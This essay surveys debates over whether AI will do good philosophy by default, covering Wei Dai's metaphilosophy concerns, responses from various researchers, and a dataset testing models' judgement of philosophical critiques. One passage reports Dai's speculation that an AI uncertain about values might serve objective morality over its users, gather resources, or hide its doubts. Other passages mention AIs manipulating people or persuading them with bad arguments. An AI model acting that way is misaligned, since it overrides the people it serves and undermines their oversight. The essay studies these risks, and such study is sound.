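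Leahy thought futures of immense suffering were extremely unlikely. He expected ordinary humane values, with firm rules about what not to do, to protect against them well enough. He argued that much of the danger comes from the utilitarian habit of trying to maximise the good, and that people could avoid most of it by aiming for "good enough". He allowed that the really good futures might depend on solving metaphilosophy, but said they also depended on humanity not going extinct within five years.

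The claim that survival comes first is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle how many people should work on each problem in the meantime, especially if one of them takes decades. Ordinary humane values don't settle all of Dai's cases either. People who don't want to maximise anything may still have to decide whether software minds can suffer, a question everyday morality doesn't clearly settle.

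Dai also chose metaphilosophy because, since about 2012, he had thought it was the least likely to make things worse of all the AI-related topics he could work on. People have done so much harm in the name of good, he wrote, that perhaps everyone should take "first do no harm" more seriously. Leahy disagreed about strategy but respected the reasoning, which he contrasted with the "mental acrobatics" of people who join AI companies to be "in the room". Dai's point is a good reason for a cautious person to choose the subject, but it doesn't show that the work will help. The work may also do harm, since a persuasive but mistaken theory could lead people to trust AIs that they shouldn't.

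They also disagreed about reputation. Leahy thought that promoting metaphilosophy left him with less credibility for promoting more practical proposals. Dai asked whether raising it had ever actually backfired on him. Leahy responded by imagining listeners, such as a politician worried about job losses, being told that future superintelligences must reason correctly about alien gods. He admitted to exaggerating for comic effect, but thought that people's instinctive rejection of such talk was often justified. His example is mainly evidence against one way of presenting the problem. An advocate could instead ask whether an AI can tell a sound moral argument from one that is merely persuasive.

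Both men wanted more time, so Dai asked how Leahy planned to get it. Leahy favoured regulation, above all a legal limit on the computing power used in a training run. He also mentioned criminal liability for developers whose models cause damage, worldwide moratoria, and an international laboratory modelled on CERN. Dai was concerned about the justification given for slowing AI. Most campaigns to slow AI warn that it may deceive people and take over, and ask for a pause until researchers solve that problem. If researchers solve it quickly, or decision-makers merely believe that they have, the pause ends with the philosophical problems still unsolved. From Dai's perspective, progress on alignment could therefore be harmful. His 2025 argument about legible problems has the same structure.

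Leahy agreed that a solution to alignment that only looked good would be really bad. He didn't see why a real solution would be bad, since aligned AIs could help with science and make society more stable. A dangerous period of misuse would follow, but he thought every good future had to pass through one. Dai preferred the term "human-AI safety problems", and repeated that the sooner researchers solved alignment, the less time would remain to work on these problems. Leahy answered that his plan would still gain a worthwhile amount of time, and that people shouldn't reject it for being imperfect.

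Two years later, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai was more explicit about how long a pause might have to last. He argued that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, judging from metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. He worried that a movement to solve such problems would attract people whose jobs and status came to depend on having good answers, which would make it harder to build support for a pause later.

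One commenter replied that no pause long enough to be useful would ever happen, and had believed this since the early 1990s. Another pointed out that people have worked on some of the problems for centuries, so a few more decades may not be enough. Dai's comparison to metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics supports that worry, because philosophers are still working on both. Two others discussed whether it makes sense to ask for a whole field to be solved. They suggested asking instead whether people will understand enough to take a particular step by the time they have to take it.

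### Three proposals to replace the question

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that metaphilosophy needs a level of its own. She argued that philosophy is something people do in the world, for reasons such as understanding each other and becoming famous, so a good enough theory of psychology and society would explain it. She drew a comparison with compilers, programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Programmers don't need a special kind of compiler to compile a compiler.

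Dai repeated that he mainly wanted to know how philosophical reasoning ought to work. Understanding how real philosophers reason might be a necessary first step, but he wanted a theory that would let an AI reason better than they do and would convince enough people to trust the AI's reasoning.

Dai cited the number of professional philosophers who are "two-boxers" about Newcomb's problem as evidence that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often fail to recognise good philosophy. In the problem, a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. An open box beside it holds a thousand dollars. Two-boxers take both, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Dai thinks this is a mistake, but two-boxers could cite the popularity of one-boxing as evidence for the same complaint. Without the theory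 he is looking for, he has no neutral way to show which side is reasoning badly.

Taylor accepted the question about "ought" and suggested treating philosophy like any other practice, so that if lying is wrong in general, it is wrong to lie about philosophy. She saw that this was circular, because people need philosophy to develop a theory of how they should act, that theory to do metaphilosophy, and metaphilosophy to do better philosophy. Her solution was to go round the circle repeatedly, using an earlier version of each theory to build a later version of the others, as programmers do with compilers. She admitted that she found parts of this confusing. Programmers can test each new compiler by running the programs it produces, but philosophers have no similar way to tell whether the latest round was an improvement.

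Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, proposed starting with that theory instead. With a mathematical account of what an agent is and how it learns, researchers could model agents that reason about philosophical questions. One model might describe an agent that invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking. Another might describe an agent that turns its intuitions into formal statements, which Kosoy sees as translating a hidden internal language into one that others can read. Each model would answer part of Dai's question.

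Kosoy didn't expect a general theory of metaphilosophy to emerge, because she doubted that "philosophy" is a natural category. She thought it consisted of the subjects that still lacked agreed criteria of success, perhaps partly by accident. Dai described philosophy similarly in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, but he hoped to find out what people are doing when they make progress on such subjects. Kosoy saw no strong reason to expect one answer for all of them.

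She acknowledged that developing a theory of agents already requires some way of judging philosophical ideas. Her standard is informal. A good answer still seems intuitive, consistent and simple after enough reflection, which includes checking special cases and comparing the answer with empirical data. She argued that the standard doesn't need to be very rigorous, since anyone who tried to solve metaphilosophy first would also have to start with an informal one. One reply was that intuitions vary, and that this is partly why philosophers fail to converge.

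The same disagreement came up in the comments on Dai's short posts in 2025. One commenter argued that computer science, especially AI theory, finally makes philosophical problems tractable, and warned against perpetual scepticism that rejects every useful idea because it starts out half-baked. Another replied that formal versions of the problems leave out whatever made people care about them, or make one answer correct by definition. The flawed formal solutions in decision theory that Dai mentioned to Irving give the second commenter some support.

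Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral philosophy, agreed with Dai that AI could worsen or exploit weaknesses in how people reason, and thought more people should work on this. But he believed Dai overestimated how hard metaphilosophy is by confusing uncertainty with indecision. Someone who is uncertain about a fact needs more evidence or better arguments. Being torn between incompatible ways of reasoning may feel the same, but more evidence won't help, and the person has to choose.

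Like Ludwig Wittgenstein, Gloor thinks philosophy should lay out the available options clearly and not supply theories. He contrasts this with a style, often associated with Oxford, that relies on ideas such as objective reasons, which he thinks will always be obscure. He sees these as two different games, with no further fact about which one people ought to play.

This would explain why decades of argument have left so many questions open. It also assumes an answer to a question Dai considers unsettled, which is whether there are facts about how people should reason. And if Gloor is right, whoever builds a powerful AI will probably make the choice for everyone else, unless people first find a way to make it together.

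### How much should rest on it

In 2026, commenters on Dai's short posts argued about what would follow if his problem were real but had no workable definition. One wanted a much narrower scope than solving every philosophical problem or finding a perfect "ground truth" for everything, which they thought was either impossible or, in most cases, out of reach without superintelligent AI. They worried that people would construct an unsolvable problem and then use the lack of a solution to justify policies with large downsides, such as AI pauses, without showing why the problem was so important to solve.

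The same commenter thought that philosophy and politics could probably secure 80 to 90 percent of the value of the future, and that the rest would be far harder to get because moral disagreements persist. People with different values could trade, for example, each giving up what matters less to them. In its 2026 interview with Dai, Forethought asked whether a good future requires philosophers to converge or well-designed institutions would be enough.

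Another commenter had reservations about Dai's approach but wanted metaphilosophy in the research portfolio as a hedge in case the main plans rest on a mistake. This commenter asked whether even one full-time researcher would be too many. Replying that existing work already covered the risk was not enough, because metaphilosophy is meant to address the possibility that people may be judging that work by bad standards. The first commenter agreed that somebody should work on metaphilosophy and objected only to the scope.

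The possibility that Dai is right is enough reason to fund one researcher, but halting AI for decades needs a much stronger case. Anyone who proposes such a halt on these grounds should be able to say what people must work out during it and how they would know they had succeeded. Dai's comparison with Schmidhuber's machine makes the second part difficult, because it implies that people may already have the right answer and be unable to tell.

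The commenter who wanted the mixed portfolio argued that narrowing the question early would push researchers back into the strategies they hoped to find an alternative to. The commenter also disliked the word "metaphilosophy", thinking it primed people to apply clumsy intuitions about philosophy, and suggested "rigorous epistemology" or "taking responsibility" without much confidence in either. In the 2023 thread, the participant who was wary of the label had proposed starting before the scope or name was settled, by collecting some interesting questions and seeing later whether they belonged together.

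## Whether capable AI will do good philosophy without special effort

The neglect of metaphilosophy would matter much less if advanced AI became good at philosophy without special effort. Several commenters on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* expected roughly this, for different reasons.

### An AI that tries to do good

One commenter asked whether all of Dai's concerns were really part of intent alignment. If a user tells an AI to "maximize ethical goodness" and it carries out plans that merely sound good, or acts on a poor guess about what goodness is, it hasn't done what the user intended, so it isn't aligned. An aligned AI with weak philosophical skills would work hard to improve them to find out what the user meant, and would avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. The commenter thought that an AI capable of groundbreaking science would surely think of both precautions, and that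 otherwise the user could ask for them.

A longer version of the argument, *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, appeared the day after Dai's post. It describes an AI that receives one command and carries it out forever as the user intended. The user's intent can be worked out by imagining how they would answer questions just after giving the command. The head of an AI company who asked for "ethical goodness" would deny having meant special treatment for friends, and would deny that the meaning should change if power later corrupted them. The user would also recognize any clearly wrong choice as wrong, so the AI would avoid it. On this view, the remaining worry is that someone with bad or different values may give the command, or that weaker AIs may have driven everyone crazy by then. A deliberately silly example of the second is an advertising campaign so persuasive that whoever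 controls the AI sincerely orders it to fill the universe with Coca-Cola.

The argument works best for mistakes that the user would recognise. If a user agrees that goodness may include things they haven't thought of, they have allowed the AI to look for those things but haven't given it a method for finding them. An AI also can't always keep its options open. Dai has described an otherwise aligned AI that must decide, during a very fast transition, which alliances to join, how to respond to threats and how to modify itself. Asking its user won't help much if the user is no better at philosophy than the AI is.

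Dai later questioned whether a philosophically competent AI would simply serve people. He argued that a competent reasoner should be uncertain about what values are, because nobody has settled the question. If there is an objective morality, perhaps the AI should serve that when it conflicts with what users want. If an agent's real values are those it would hold after long reflection, the AI's values may differ from any human's. An AI that took these possibilities seriously might keep its own options open by gathering resources to use once it had worked out what is right, as Dai thinks a careful human should. Training that suppresses this behaviour could also distort the reasoning behind it. The AI might adopt the convenient belief that there are no moral facts, exempt its own values from doubt, or learn to hide its doubts.

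Dai was unsure how much weight to give this argument. One reply was that separate systems could research philosophy, plan for human institutions and follow instructions, so that no single system would face the conflict. Dai acknowledged that the argument also assumes an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its behaviour. People often keep promises without having decided what makes promises binding, so uncertainty about values need not weaken a commitment. Nobody knows whether training would make AIs keep their commitments in the same way.

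### Ideas that any capable mind might reach

Another commenter on Dai's 2023 post thought that some concepts are "spotlighted", meaning that they are simple to describe mathematically and useful in many possible worlds, so many kinds of mind will arrive at them. Noticing these concepts and reasoning about them correctly is also useful, which suggested to the commenter that practical AIs are unlikely to struggle with philosophy. The commenter acknowledged that some exotic minds might never converge, and that a concept many minds share need not be true. The argument is most plausible for subjects like probability, where an agent that reasons badly will tend to lose out, and less plausible for questions like whether insects suffer, where an agent may lose nothing by being wrong.

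A third commenter favoured the theory that philosophy is conceptual analysis, in which people define a concept by testing it on cases. Someone who thinks ravens must be black can imagine a grey one, notice that they would still call it a raven, and drop blackness from the definition. To do this, an AI would have to imagine situations, apply its usual concepts to them and propose definitions. The commenter thought a general enough AI could do this without learning from philosophers, and would have a reason to do it because clear concepts are useful. The commenter worried more about powerful but narrow systems, since some of their reasoning might be fixed in advance and leave them with blind spots.

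Dai asked what the AI should do when people's intuitions differ, when nearly everyone is wrong, or when a question is so new that people have no intuitions about it. The commenter answered that intuitions are infallible when they are certain, since they only show how a person uses a term, and that most disagreements come from ambiguous words or unclear problems. That may be true of the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, but the answer helps less with new questions, which an AI in a rapidly changing world would face most often.

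Lukas Gloor thought people could supply the judgement. He wrote that almost all the prominent alignment researchers in effective altruism share his approach to philosophy, which does without objective moral facts and explains puzzling concepts in simpler terms. He expected to be satisfied with the resulting philosophy if these researchers labelled the training data and also solved alignment in an ambitious way. Someone who disagreed with their approach would have much less reason to be satisfied.

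### Dai's doubts about language models

Language models were turning out to be competent at a surprisingly wide range of tasks, and one commenter asked why philosophy should be an exception. Dai wasn't sure that it would be, but thought it very risky to depend on models being good at philosophy by default. People often can't recognise good philosophy, so even if a model had learned to do it, users might not know which philosophers to ask it to emulate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback might remove the skill by rewarding arguments that merely look good. Philosophy might also be hard for machine learning, or for a particular model design. Developers might never discover this because the model was so good at producing arguments that people like, or they might discover it only after building the system, when nobody would want to tell investors that their money was lost.

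Dai again cited the popularity of two-boxing in Newcomb's problem as evidence that people fail to recognise good philosophy. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, people who take only the closed box receive $990,000 on average, and people who take both receive $11,000. Two-boxers accept these figures, but reply that taking both adds a thousand dollars whatever the closed box already holds.

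Dai put the split among philosophers on Newcomb's problem at roughly half and half. If the problem has one right answer, many philosophers must be wrong, but the split doesn't show which ones. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, an April 2026 post, explained that some two-boxers don't regard a fully predictable choice as free, so they ignore the possibility that they are perfectly predictable and use whatever freedom they have to take the extra thousand. The defender of conceptual analysis suggested that the two camps are answering different questions, one about the most useful act and the other about the most useful general way of making decisions. If so, both camps could be right. A developer who wants to train a model on philosophers' verdicts would still have no agreed verdict to use. And if decision theories, like goals, are free parameters that training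 has to set, greater intelligence won't lead the model to one answer.

### The comparison with drawing hands

In January 2024 Dai published *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*. Image generators could then produce convincing landscapes, but they drew hands with six fingers or two thumbs. Dai took this as a warning that an AI can be much worse at one task than at others that seem similar. Hands are difficult because they take many poses, other objects often hide part of them, and good pictures of them make up little of the training data. But Dai didn't consider them a very hard problem in the long run, because people understand their anatomy, can see at once when a picture is wrong, and can take more photographs. Good examples of philosophy are also scarce, and philosophy has none of these advantages.

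Dai reported that by 2025 image generators had become much better at drawing hands, but leading models still couldn't count fingers. Shown a picture with eight fingers, three models answered ten and a fourth answered twelve. The improvement in drawing fits his view that the problem with hands was fixable, but it doesn't tell us much about whether AI will do good philosophy.

John Wentworth suspected that the landscapes had been just as bad as the hands, and that people were less sensitive to their flaws. Dai pointed out that no human artist who could paint such landscapes would draw hands that badly. If Wentworth was right, the comparison would be more worrying, because philosophy would be like the landscapes, whose errors few people notice.

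A critic asked why AIs wouldn't become competent at philosophy by default, by learning from existing philosophical writing and human evaluation. They thought people would notice if AIs were bad at philosophy and would refuse to hand power to them, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. The critic saw philosophy that looks good but isn't as one case of a general problem, how to reward honest and competent work, and preferred to work on that.

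Dai expected the general effort to fail. He also feared that technology would keep outpacing philosophy, that people might use technology to lock in their current religions and ideologies, and that AIs trained to persuade would produce bad arguments people couldn't resist. He said he was uncertain about many of the critic's questions, but thought this uncertainty left a lot of room for risk. The comparison with mathematicians is weak because other people can check a mathematician's proofs. Dai has also worried that people will come to trust AIs that only seem to get better at philosophy.

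### Whether philosophy is another science

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes a view that would make capable AI more likely to do good philosophy without special effort. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, considers philosophy a science in the same way that mathematics is. He thinks it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers. If so, AIs that can automate the other sciences should be able to automate philosophy too, with many copies working on separate parts of a problem at once. The post's author wanted to publicise this view but thought Dai was more likely to be correct.

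One reply was that philosophy has no formal theory comparable to even the imperfect ones we have for mathematics and science, which is odd if philosophy is just one more science. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. The reply shows that philosophers don't understand their own method well, but not that an AI would have to understand it to do good philosophy. People did science for centuries without Solomonoff induction, and models can learn from examples and checked answers without a theory of the subject. The shortage of checked answers is a more serious obstacle to automating philosophy than the lack of a formal theory.

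Dai thinks some philosophical problems are more tractable than others. In a draft of *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, he described some, such as decision theory, as relatively technical problems where people can largely see what a solution would look like and might reasonably hope for help from AIs. He worried that readers had taken these to be the problems he mainly meant.

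### Ability and inclination

Carlsmith's January 2026 essay distinguishes an AI's ability to do philosophy from its disposition to do it in the way people would endorse on reflection. He expects the ability to come by default eventually, since an AI that is better than humans at everything will also be better at philosophy. He is more worried about disposition. A superintelligence might know how people would extend their idea of honesty to a strange new case but not care about extending it that way itself. He calls the goal "human-like" philosophy because there may be no objectively correct way to extend such ideas, particularly in ethics.

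Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of a question that an AI can't always settle by asking people. The situation may be too complicated for a person to understand, or there may be no time. The AI may also foresee that the wording of its question will determine the answer, so asking could itself be manipulation. Most of the worst behaviour, such as killing people or lying about motives, can be recognised as bad without subtle philosophy. Carlsmith would therefore build AIs that avoid such behaviour first, then use them to help with harder questions. He accepts that the question of manipulation may need an answer sooner, because those AIs could manipulate the people they help.

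He suggests collecting expert examples of philosophical reasoning, having experts evaluate the AIs' work, using AIs to help people judge reasoning beyond their own level, and studying how models behave when they reflect on their values. Dai welcomed the attention but thought the essay understated the difficulties. He argued that human feedback is slow and expensive, and may be unsafe once a superhuman AI is optimising for it. He thought methods for helping people supervise stronger AIs had looked underwhelming, and that an AI might seem competent while missing important parts of human philosophy. He also argued that philosophers disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone or somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and he found neither acceptable.

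Carlsmith and Dai disagree less about ability than it first appears. Carlsmith's claim is about sufficiently advanced AI, and he agrees that it may matter how early the ability arrives. Dai is concerned with a period when AIs surpass people in most fields but lag in philosophy, and he thinks it would be too late to stop by then. He later noticed that this problem might be avoided if the AIs realised they were bad at philosophy and understood the implications. He expected them to lack that insight by default too, but thought it might be somewhat easier to instil than philosophical competence.

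### What tests have found

Direct tests are scarce. The most relevant is *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), which covers questions that have no accessible right answer or accepted method but on which argument can make progress. It rests on the assumption that people can judge an argument more reliably than a conclusion. For instance, two people who disagree about utilitarianism may still agree that an objection to it is serious. The dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts on subjects including ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and AI safety. Experts scored each critique on qualities such as how central the issue was, how well the critique attacked that issue and whether its claims were true.

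The researchers then asked models to rate the critiques. A model was penalised when it ranked two critiques of the same text in the opposite order from Emery Cooper, the main rater, and the penalty was the difference between her two scores. Random ratings had an average penalty of 0.173. GPT-5 did best with 0.080, Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.090, and a few small models did no better than chance. Newer and larger models generally did better, which gives some support to the view that philosophical judgement improves with general ability.

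Letting models reason at length before answering made no consistent difference. Claude Opus 4.1's penalty fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over well to conceptual questions. If they are right, AI that succeeds at proving major theorems, where a computer can check the proof, won't automatically be as good at philosophy.

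One of the larger failures involved a critique of an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts. The argument's premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique's objection was that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only reports what she believes, and the moral assumption is in the second, which implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Three experts gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, and Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

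These results measure agreement with a handful of people, mostly Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The dataset is a small version of the labelling that Gloor proposed, and he contributed 43 ratings to it. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by recognising writing style, because the long critiques they wrote themselves are nearly always strong and the model-written ones are disproportionately weak. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist.

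Other research is further from Dai's question. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, test whether models understand theories about the nature of law and can apply them in legal reasoning, which is different from judging which theory is right. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes questions resembling Newcomb's problem, some of them about attitudes, such as whether an agent should cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but uses them to measure how often two models give the same answer. The review *From Text to Discovery* (2026) mentions research in which GPT-3 produced text comparable to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, and adds that such imitations are especially convincing to non-specialists. That is closer to evidence for Dai's worry about arguments that look good than to evidence of competence. Bentham's Bulldog ranks current models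 above most undergraduates and below doctoral students in philosophy, but this is one writer's impression.

### Two plans for deliberate training

Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic than Dai, but doesn't rely entirely on AI becoming good at philosophy without special effort. He is unsure, and gives odds of perhaps 60 percent that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One reason for his optimism is that evolution gave humans some philosophical ability without selecting for it.

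In one plan he describes, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agree with the conclusions. The best AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognise philosophy better than its own. People can often do that, since it is easier to see that Derek Parfit is a good philosopher than to write like him. But an early mistake about what counts as good reasoning could pass to every later generation. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for Forethought's podcast, doubted that repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

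The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust that AI's answers in philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog considers this perhaps the most promising approach, but acknowledges that morality may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which success at forecasting wouldn't reveal. He would also look for agreement among AIs that reason in different ways. Their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all learned their intuitions from the same human writing.
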